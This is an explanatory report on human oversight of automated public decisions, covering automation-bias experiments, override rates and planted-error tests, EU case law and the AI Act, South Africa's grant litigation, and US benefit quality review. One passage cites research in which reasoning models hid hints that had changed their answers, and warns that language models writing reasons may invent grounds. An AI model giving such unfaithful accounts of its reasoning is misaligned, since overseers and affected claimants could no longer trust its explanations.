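Misleading confidence labels did the most damage by causing people to reject good advice. Fregosi and colleagues calculated an index for participants who first answered wrongly and then saw the right answer. A value above 1 means more of them rejected the advice than accepted it. The index was 0.54 when the right answer was labelled high-confidence and 6.29 when it was labelled low-confidence. A similar index compares participants who abandoned a right answer for wrong advice with those who kept it. It rose from 0.14 to 0.46 when the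 wrong advice was labelled high-confidence but stayed below 1, so most people who had been right at first kept their answer.

Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but they count every confident error as miscalibrated, which is stricter than the definition of calibration given earlier. The helpful labels separated right from wrong answers perfectly, which no agency can expect of a real system. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

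An official who sees "95%" beside a mistaken household finding may take it as a reason not to open the file. Hiding the score would remove that temptation, but also the useful warning that a low score gives. The agency could instead hide high scores and show only a list of specific problems to check, such as an unreadable payslip, though the puzzle experiment did not test this.

### Explanations

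Explanations have had mixed results in experiments. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which explanations had no significant effect on people's trust and could make their decisions less accurate. In another, people accepted advice more often when it came with an explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate.

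Daish and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, a chart of how biased the system was and which features contributed to the bias. They recruited 48 people in the United States with no expertise in parole and showed them profiles based on real criminal records. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation to grant or deny parole, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. A decision counted as right if it denied parole to someone who had reoffended or granted it to someone who had not. The researchers made exactly half the recommendations wrong and generated the charts at random.

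| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Right decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

The chart did not significantly change how often participants agreed with the AI (p = 0.305). Because there were only two possible decisions and half the recommendations were right, the rates at which participants accepted right recommendations and rejected wrong ones can be calculated from the agreement and accuracy figures. Without the chart, participants accepted about 68% of right recommendations and rejected about 51% of wrong ones. With it, they accepted 66% and rejected 53%. They rejected slightly more recommendations of both kinds with the chart, but were hardly any better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They also found the system harder to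 use.

This was not a fair test of whether explanations can expose errors, because the random charts contained no information about which recommendations were wrong. Participants also had trouble reading the charts. They correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

Daish and colleagues emphasise that decisions became fairer, but there is reason to doubt that the charts reduced bias. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points when participants decided alone, 17 with recommendations and 11 with charts. The number of decisions doubled at each stage, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort their results. However, a participant who was right 60% of the time for both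 groups would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points, close to those observed.

They also report that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when participants worked alone to 63% with charts. The 45% figure is an average of individual participants' percentages, some based on very few denials. Across all participants, more than half the denials must have been correct, because overall accuracy was 60% and half the candidates had reoffended. The real improvement was therefore probably smaller.

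An official could check a specific reason, such as the number of nights the brother stays, against the file. A chart of the system's average bias is little help in judging whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

### Green's argument against human oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts from around the world that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None of these seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that officials should be able to override the system, understand how it works and avoid depending on it.

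Green argues that rules requiring human oversight assume officials know when to override a recommendation, and that most people lack this ability even when they have full authority to override. The rules then let governments adopt flawed systems on the assumption that a person will catch the mistakes. When the person misses one, the agency and its supplier can blame that person. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but an overseer who is aware of it can still lack a fact needed to spot a mistake.

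Some evidence suggests that officials defer too much to automated tools. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Other evidence suggests that officials override tools badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions often detained defendants whom a risk tool had recommended for release, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. An oversight rule could not have given these judges more discretion. The higher detention rate does not prove that every override was wrong, but the racial difference is hard to explain as a correction of the tool's errors.

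The Allegheny study is the main counter-example. Green acknowledges it but also cites a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The county had cited staff discretion as a reason to expect "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" from the tool. Its staff largely justified that confidence when the tool understated a risk, though less clearly when it overstated one. The study suggests that people can compensate for a faulty system when they have independent evidence and experience in using it, but it does not show that a right to override is enough when they have neither.

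As a remedy, Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could examine the justification, and the agency could not start until it received approval. The Allegheny evidence came from an accidental fault after the tool was already in use. It is sensible to make agencies show beforehand that oversight works, so that they don't have to wait for an accident to learn whether their reviewers catch errors.

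Caputo (2026) makes a related proposal in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. American agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system with its purpose, test results, monitoring and version history, and courts would give more weight to decisions by agencies that had audited their systems. The dossier could include the reviewers' two rates, which an agency would need to measure again when it changed the system.

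### Override rates

The simplest way to monitor reviewers is to count how often they override the system, but the count is easy to misread. In the following example, each reviewer receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and overrides 38.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Right recommendations rejected | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only wrong recommendations | 38 | 0 | 62 |
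| Reviewer from the first example | 20 | 18 | 98 |
| Overrides at random | about 4 | about 34 | about 130 |

The override rate of 3.8% could come from the best reviewer or from one who picks files at random. It does set an upper limit on the catch rate, because a reviewer who overrides 38 of 1,000 recommendations can catch at most 38 of the 100 errors. If an official overrides only one in 1,000, the limit is 1%, and the agency can conclude that the review is not working. To calculate the limit, the agency needs a separate estimate of the system's error rate.

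Override rates can also reveal a sudden change after a software update, or an official who differs sharply from colleagues with similar cases. An agency can compare the rates across groups of claimants to look for selective adherence, although a difference may have a legitimate explanation in the case files. Setting a target for override rates would be counterproductive, because officials could meet it by rejecting recommendations they had not read.

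### Planted errors

An agency can measure the catch rate directly by mixing files with recommendations known to be wrong into officials' ordinary work. It should also include files with recommendations known to be right, since an official who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Experts must determine the right answers beforehand, and the agency must make sure that no decision on a planted file reaches a real claimant.

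The test needs a fair number of files. If officials catch 10 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 33%. This result is enough to show that officials miss most errors, but not to rank individual officials who have each seen only a few planted files.

Planted errors show how officials respond to the kinds of mistake the test's designers thought of. Designers can easily plant wrong dates and mismatched names, but a wrong legal rule is harder to plant if they believe the rule is correct. In the housing example, experts who rely on the agency's faulty manual may mark an unlawful refusal as correct, and an official who approves it will then pass the test.

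Officials may also work more carefully if they recognise the planted files or know they are being tested. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered it unethical to run a randomised trial that exposed real child protection cases to wrong scores. Testing officials on closed files avoids that danger, but they may behave differently when no child is at risk.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

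An agency can instead have officials record their own decisions before they see the system's recommendation, as participants did in the puzzle experiment. It can then see who changed a decision after reading the recommendation. Once experts have decided a sample of these cases again, the agency can also count how often the change corrected an error and how often it introduced one.

Suppose each case has two possible outcomes, and officials deciding alone are wrong in 15% of cases while the system is wrong in 10%. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 22% of cases, which the agency can send to a second official. They agree on the wrong answer in 1.5% of cases, and nothing draws attention to those errors. If the system errs only in cases where the official also errs, they disagree in 5% of cases and agree on the wrong answer in 10%. Errors are likely to coincide when the system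 was trained on the decisions of officials who followed the same manual.

Recording a decision before seeing the system's recommendation does not stop people from abandoning it. Some participants in the puzzle experiment gave up right answers when the system confidently offered wrong ones. Busy officials might also enter a hasty first decision because they know a recommendation will follow. Officials who take the step seriously must read the whole file, which uses up most of the time automation saves, so an agency may be able to require it only for a random sample of cases.

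## European law on explaining and overseeing automated decisions

In the European Union, a decision can be unlawful if an official merely approves whatever an automated system recommends. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds both companies and public bodies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted both articles in disputes over credit scores.

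### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

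The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, rejected that argument. Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability, and SCHUFA calculated it automatically. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient, which made the effect significant. Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it.

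The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally lacks the information to explain it. The US government defended SAVE with an argument like SCHUFA's.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the outcome of the case depended on a finding of fact about how banks behave. The same score could count as a decision in one office and as advice in another. Staff in Allegheny County often declined to investigate reports labelled "mandatory", so a European court would have had difficulty finding that the score determined the outcome there. A benefit office whose staff accept 99% of "one household" findings would find it harder to argue that its staff make the decisions. It could reply that they read every file and agreed because the findings were right, but it would need evidence, such as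 how often they catch deliberately planted errors.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to a public body two weeks later. The public employment service had developed a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which influenced the support they would get. Its advisers were supposed to make the final decision. The court held that the estimate could still be an automated decision if it largely determined the grouping, and sent the case back to establish whether it did.

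Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Public bodies will usually need legal authorisation. For decisions based on contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest the decision. It does not list these rights for decisions authorised by law, but the CJEU held that the authorising law must guarantee at least the same rights.

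Such a law must also require "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" and measures to minimise errors. The Court set no maximum error rate and did not mention calibration, but an agency that had never tested its classifier's scores would struggle to show that it had met this requirement.

### What the person must be told

In the Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court ruled that the explanation was insufficient. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying Dun & Bradstreet had already done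 enough.

CK challenged the city's refusal, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her verify this information, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

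The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) instead defined the right as one to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It must also make clear which of the person's data the system used, however complex the system is. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant, CK, how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

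This standard follows from the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest a decision. Most people could do little with a formula. Experts could do more, but Article 15 gives a right of access to the individual and does not provide for general audits.

The words "actually applied" matter because CK had been given an account that did not match what had happened to her. The Court held that the company must explain any difference between the result it had shown her and the profile behind the refusal. Article 15 also gives people access to the underlying data, so they can separately check it for errors and demand that the company correct them.

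Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and an Austrian statute generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores the expert wanted for comparison. A public body that bought its classifier from a supplier should expect to follow the same procedure.

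### Four kinds of explanation

The Court did not decide what form an explanation should take. In the housing case, the classifier had learned the manual's three-night rule instead of the statute's test of shared living costs. The agency could explain the refusal in at least four ways.

| Kind of explanation | Example | What it may miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of rules | "One household, so we added your brother's 1,400 euros; total above the limit; refused" | Whether the finding and the rule are correct |
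| Weight of each input | "The number of nights your brother stays raised the score most" | Whether nights should count at all |
| Counterfactual | "If he had stayed two nights, we would have found two households" | Other changes that would also have altered the result |
| Reason written by a language model | "Your brother belongs to your household because you share living costs" | How the system actually reached the result |

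A trace can show every step a rule engine took to reach a decision. If the Australian government had sent the invented warehouse worker a trace, it would have shown $26,000 divided by 26, and she could have objected that she earned nothing in the second half of the year. A neural network has no list of steps that a person could read, so agencies that use one explain its decisions with weights or counterfactuals.

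Suppose a council lends tenants money for a rental deposit and refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is 0.5 or more. Its model uses the number of missed payments in the past year, $m$, and the number of years at the current address, $y$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1 + 0.9\,m - 0.5\,y$$

An applicant with three missed payments and two years at her address has log-odds of −1 + 2.7 − 1.0 = 0.7, or a probability of 0.67, so the council refuses the loan. With two missed payments, the log-odds would be −0.2 and the probability 0.45, below the cut-off. The council can therefore tell her, "If you had missed one fewer payment, we would have lent you the money."

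This statement about the model is true even if the third missed payment belongs to another tenant with the same name. In that case it is useful, because it shows her which entry to dispute. It is also true if the statute lets the council consider only income, but then she would need to know the legal rule to see that the refusal was unlawful.

A longer stay at her address would also have changed the result. With three years there the probability would be 0.55, still too high, but with four it would be 0.43. The council could truthfully tell her that two more years would have been enough. If she received only this explanation, she might wait two years and never learn about the false payment record. An agency can influence which errors people find by choosing which true counterfactual to give them.

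The weight of each factor depends on a similar choice, the baseline it is measured from. Measured from zero, the missed payments add 2.7 to her log-odds and the years at her address subtract 1.0, so the missed payments appear to be the whole problem. If the average applicant has one missed payment and six years at the same address, then compared with that person, her missed payments add 1.8 and her short stay adds 2.0, so the short stay is the larger factor. Both calculations describe the same model correctly. For a neural network, software has to estimate these contributions, for example by changing the inputs and seeing how the score changes, so the figures may also be inaccurate.

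### Reasons written by a language model

Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, consider an agency that scores claims by the words they contain and then has a language model write the reasons. They argue that due process requires the agency to identify the grounds for its decision, and that the model would instead produce a plausible imitation of past explanations written by people, because predicting the next word is different from understanding a claim. They would accept scoring for humanitarian purposes, such as speeding up urgent claims, if it stays separate from proceedings that require a justification.

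The last row of the table illustrates their concern. A language model that can draw on the statute could write that the brother and sister share living costs, because a lawful refusal requires it, and this would make the unlawful refusal look lawful. But the siblings do not share costs, and the classifier did not use information about costs. An accurate explanation would have cited the three nights a week, which would have exposed the error in the manual.

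Experiments suggest that language models often omit what influenced them, even when they explain their own answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models now available to agencies may do better. Explaining a separate classifier's score is harder, because the language model may have no access to the process that produced the score.

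There is also a good case for using language models to write reasons. A model could have explained Robodebt's calculation clearly in the recipient's first language. Officials do not always record their actual reasons either. Some decide first and find the grounds later, and courts generally examine whether the stated grounds support the decision. An official who checks a generated draft against the file and adopts it could give better reasons than an overworked colleague who picks a standard paragraph.

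These arguments are strongest when the model only rephrases findings that the agency has already recorded, because anyone can then compare each sentence with the record. If the agency has recorded only a score, the model has to invent the grounds, and an official who approves the text may not notice. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, such a text would probably fail to explain the procedure "actually applied", although the Court did not consider generated reasons.

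### The duty to give reasons

Administrative law requires more than an explanation of the system. Under section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, a written decision must generally state the main factual and legal grounds, and if the agency had discretion, it should also give the considerations behind its choice. The council in the loan example would have to state that it found three missed payments and name the provision that allows a refusal on that basis. If no such provision exists, this requirement would expose the defect, which the counterfactual could not do.

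The German act exempts decisions made with automatic equipment from the duty to give reasons when the circumstances do not call for them. An agency can also supply missing reasons later, even during court proceedings. This avoids repeating sound decisions over a formality, but it also gives an agency with an unexplained score time to produce grounds that played no part in the decision.

French law requires an agency, on request, to tell the person how far an algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, what weights it applied to the person's situation, and what operations it carried out. The agency can withhold legally protected secrets. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council held that an agency may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control. A classifier that the agency trains once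 and then leaves unchanged could meet that requirement, but the agency must be able to explain in detail how the classifier processed the case.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems before and during use. Articles 13 to 15 set design requirements that the provider, usually the developer or supplier, must meet. Article 86 binds the deployer, such as a benefit agency.

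| Article | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 13 | The provider must give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups, and that help them interpret its output |
| 14 | The design must let people oversee the system effectively, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop it |
| 15 | The system must be appropriately accurate throughout its life, and the instructions must declare the accuracy levels and metrics |
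| 86 | On request, the deployer must give an affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The Act does not set a minimum accuracy, as Yorke noted from official guidance, and Article 15 does not expressly require calibration. For the earlier 1,000 determinations, a provider could declare an overall accuracy of 87% without stating the error rate among the automatic decisions, although an agency would need both figures. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, but it does not require anyone to measure how many errors those people catch.

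All four articles apply to high-risk systems, though Article 86 covers only some of them. An annex to the Act lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category, unless it profiles people. The annex does not mention land registration.

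The Act also covers only systems that infer how to produce their output. One of its recitals excludes programs that just carry out rules written by people, so the Act probably wouldn't cover a European version of Robodebt. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply, because it covers automated processing of any kind. So an agency can't assume that a simple program without AI is lightly regulated.

Article 86 fills a gap in the GDPR by covering decisions an official makes on the basis of a system's output, even if the automation is not decisive. In the housing case, it could help an applicant whose file went to an official at a confidence of 0.80. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

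The high-risk requirements were due to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

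It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is in a separate chapter that was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it covers only systems classified as high-risk. A claimant who invokes it before December 2027 may face the objection that the classification rules do not yet apply. Until then, the GDPR and national administrative law are the safer basis for demanding an explanation.

### South Africa's social relief grant

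A South African court reviewed the automated vetting of grant applicants by examining the rules that the system applied. The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as pandemic aid for adults aged 18 to 59 and now pays 370 rand a month. Under regulations introduced in 2022, people could apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checked their means against bank data and records on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. If the bank result conflicted with the other records, the regulations treated the bank result as conclusive.

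The bank check showed how much money had come into an account but not why. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit could be a loan or money for someone else. Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her sister to buy school uniforms for the sister's children. The deposit exceeds the R624 income threshold, so SASSA would refuse the grant. A notice that said "you received R700 this month" would explain the refusal truthfully.

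The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations and filed testimony from 79 people, according to Daily Maverick (2026). Their arguments, set out in the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), included a 2021 research estimate that the checks falsely rejected 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The researchers inferred this figure from how often people change jobs and from officials' accounts that the unemployment data was one to two years old. Nobody reassessed a sample of claims to confirm it.

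The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available for such a large programme. It argued that the check excluded illegitimate claims and that the people who passed would clearly be the neediest. Even if that is true, a test that approves hardly anyone who is ineligible can still refuse millions who are eligible.

The Treasury also pointed to the right of appeal, but applicants could not submit new evidence, so the woman in the example could not have shown where the R700 came from. The government conceded in court that this procedure was too narrow. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the groups' claim that 99% of appeals fail. That rate is not evidence that the original refusals were right, because an appeal that considers the same data will usually produce the same answer.

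In January 2025 Judge Twala ruled for the groups. According to Daily Maverick's *High court declares SRD grant regulations unconstitutional* (2025), he held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that other financial support counts only if it is regular and the person has a legal right to it. On that reading, the sister's R700 is not income. He also declared the database checks, the bank verification and the online-only application process unconstitutional. More accurate bank data would not have fixed the main defect, because the regulations let SASSA count money that is not income under this definition.

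Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) reports that the judge found the barriers also served to keep spending within the budget. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people of eligible age had incomes below the threshold, while the groups calculated that the 2024/25 budget would cover only about 8 million. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when the 2022 regulations took effect. Gaffley attributes the decline to the digital application process, but the same regulations lowered the income threshold from R595 to R350, so automation alone does not explain it. The government later raised the threshold to R624 in a settlement.

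The High Court gave the government leave to appeal because the case was complex and serious, according to allAfrica. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones or internet access (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the grant until March 2028, but the social development department says it cannot finalise a permanent replacement until the court decides.

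## Checking decisions after they are made in US benefit programmes

A public body can learn little about its error rate from appeal results, because few people appeal, and hardly anyone appeals against a decision that wrongly gave them money. To estimate how many of its decisions are wrong, an agency needs quality review, which means deciding a random sample of cases again. Large US benefit programmes have long done some form of this, with very uneven results.

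### Why appeals mislead

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims. It approves 6,000, of which 300 should have been refused, and refuses 4,000, of which 300 should have been approved. Its error rate is 6%. Of the 300 people it wrongly refused, 60 appeal and win. Of the 3,700 it rightly refused, 40 appeal and lose.

In this example 60% of appeals succeed, which is ten times the real error rate. Yet the appeals expose only 60 of the 600 errors, and none of the 300 wrong approvals. If the agency sent less informative letters and half as many people appealed, fewer appeals would succeed even though the decisions were no better.

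Soon after the Supreme Court's 1970 ruling on hearings for welfare recipients, the Yale scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that fair hearings could not assure accuracy on their own and that agencies also needed a system of quality assurance, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, called for such systems in 1973 and again in December 2021, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022). Even a perfect hearing corrects only one person's case. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, continued for years after tribunals had rejected income averaging.

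### How states measure errors in food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 36 million Americans buy food. States decide the claims, and until now the federal government has paid for the benefits. Every month each state draws a random sample of the households it has paid. Reviewers check each household's circumstances again, usually with an interview, and work out what it should have received. Federal staff then repeat some of these reviews, and the state's official error rate takes account of any differences they find. The federal check is important because states have a reason to be lenient when they review their own work.

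The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by the benefits paid. If two households are each due $300 and one gets $340 while the other gets $270, the errors add up to $70 out of $610, or 11.5%, although the state has overspent by only $10. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the national rate at 10.62% ($10.1 billion) for fiscal year 2025, down from 10.93% the year before. Some of that $10.1 billion is money that households should have received and did not, though the department describes the rate as evidence of waste.

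A payment error is also different from a legal error. If a family gets the right amount but the notice omits the reasons the law requires, the determination is defective even though the payment error is zero. Families the state wrongly refuses get no payment, so they do not appear in the main error rate, and states review a separate sample of refusals and terminations. Conversely, a household that fails to report a new job can cause an overpayment even though the official's decision was right when made.

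The payment error rate does not measure fraud either, as USDA (2025) said. Experts quoted in CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* said that most payment errors are unintentional. The errors often result from complex rules, changing work hours or missing paperwork. The rate also leaves out common forms of fraud, such as selling benefits for cash or stealing card details, because these do not change how much a household is entitled to. Federal auditors have cited earlier data that put the cost of fraud at about $1 billion a year.

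Estimates of fraud can be too high if investigators count routine mistakes as fraud. Global Food Institute's *Stacy Dean Weighs In on Public Trust Amid SNAP Scrutiny* relays a report that Ohio and Georgia disputed the methods the US Department of Agriculture's inspector general used to look for potential fraud in their states. Ohio got its estimate reduced by tens of millions of dollars.

### Penalties and the tools states have bought

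From October 2027, most states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits. The share is 5% for rates from 6% to just under 8%, 10% for rates from 8% to just under 10%, and 15% for rates of 10% or more. Grocery Dive reports that states can choose their 2025 or 2026 rate for the first year. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* cites a Brookings analysis which found that 35 states could have to pay, based on the 2025 rates. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* criticises Congress for penalising more accurate states by letting those with particularly high error rates wait up to two years longer.

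With these steps, a small difference in the error rate can cost a state a large sum. A state that pays out $1 billion in benefits would owe $100 million at an error rate of 9.9% and $150 million at 10.1%. Chance alone can move a state's measured rate across the 10% threshold. If 19% of households had an error equal to half the average benefit, the true rate would be 9.5%, but a sample of 1,000 households would give a rate of 10% or more about one year in five.

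The penalties also give states a reason to refuse doubtful claims. In an invented example, a state pays 1,000 households $300 a month each. The 100 households with irregular earnings account for $20,000 of errors and the other 900 for $10,000, so the error rate is 10%. The state then demands more documents and ends food assistance for 50 of the 100, although 45 of those 50 are eligible. If the errors among households with irregular earnings fall by half, the error rate drops to $20,000 out of $285,000, or 7%, and the state's share of the cost falls from 15% to 5%.

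Several states have bought AI tools to catch errors before or after they pay benefits. Most of the details below come from Blake, who drew on a Proof News investigation.

| State | Cost | Use | Reported so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Not reported | Flags possible errors before staff approve a case | $150,000 in potential errors |
| Nevada | About $1 million | Gives cases a risk score so that staff can check the riskiest | $130,000 a month in overpayments during the first two months |
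| West Virginia | Nearly $900,000 | Runs the same software as Nevada | Fully operational by early 2027 |
| Florida | $4 million | Searches eligibility decisions for errors and their causes | Contract signed in September 2026 |

None of these figures shows how accurate a tool is. Michigan has not disclosed how often its system flags a correct case. State officials said the system had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the $150,000 came from about 1,500 of those cases, or about $100 a case, while Blake's account implies that it came from all 17,500, or less than $9 a case. The $150,000 is also a total of potential errors, which staff may not have confirmed. The ACLU, a civil rights organisation, has asked the state for evidence that the system works, especially on complicated applications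 and those from people who speak English as a second language.

Nevada's figure comes from the supplier, SAS, and covers only overpayments. The state says the system has not led to wrongful denials or delays. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers still make the decisions.

Florida's new tool cannot have caused the rise in the state's unofficial SNAP error rate, from 14.49% for the period to March 2026 to 14.61% for the period to May, because the state signed its contract on 11 September. The rise is therefore poor evidence for the suggestion in WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) that the legislature's effort to lower errors appears to have had the opposite effect. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, points out that the 2025 national rate mostly reflects how states worked before Congress passed the new law, so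 that rate is equally poor evidence about the law.

States could test their tools on the random samples they already have. Suppose reviewers decided 1,000 cases again and found errors in 200. The state then runs its tool on the same files as they stood before approval, and the tool flags 150 cases, 90 of which are among the 200. This means 60% of its flags are right and it catches 45% of the errors. Staff who check only the flagged cases can calculate the 60% but not the 45%.

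### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

How much a random sample reveals depends on the standard that reviewers apply to it. A veteran who is refused disability compensation or other benefits by the Department of Veterans Affairs can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals and, if that fails, to an independent court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The court often remands cases, which means it sends them back to the Board for a new decision.

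From 1998 the Board had a team of experienced staff attorneys review randomly selected draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that the court sent back.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used the random selection as a natural experiment. The review team had checked between 5% and 10% of drafts, chosen at random. The reviewed and unreviewed drafts should therefore have been equally good to begin with, so any later difference in their outcomes would be an effect of the review. The researchers compared appeals and court outcomes across nearly 600,000 cases, most of them from 2003 to 2016. David Ames, one of the researchers, had run the review office.

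The review had no appreciable effect on either appeals or reversals, and the large number of cases made the estimates precise. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, reports that even decisions the reviewers had found free of error were about as likely to be appealed as decisions nobody had reviewed.

The Board reported that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) reports that when veterans appealed decisions the team had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them.

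Appeal bias could account for some of this gap. If veterans appealed one decision in ten and the court remanded 80% of those, remands would affect 8% of all decisions, and an accuracy rate of 92% would be possible. But the researchers also compared the Board's team with the court on the same decisions, which removes the effect of who appeals. The team found defective reasons at one-sixth of the court's rate.

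### How a lenient standard raises accuracy

The Board's team and the court looked for different things. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the Board's later procedure in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). Reviewers counted only "undebatable" errors, out of respect for the judges' discretion. The team could report an error to the judge only if most members and the team's chief agreed on it.

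Suppose one doctor attributes a veteran's knee injury to military service, another attributes it to age, and the judge accepts the second opinion without explaining why. A reviewer may find no undebatable error, because a judge could reasonably prefer either doctor. But the court must consider whether the Board gave adequate reasons for its findings, as the statute requires, and would probably send this case back. About three-quarters of the reasons for remand that GAO analysed were of this kind.

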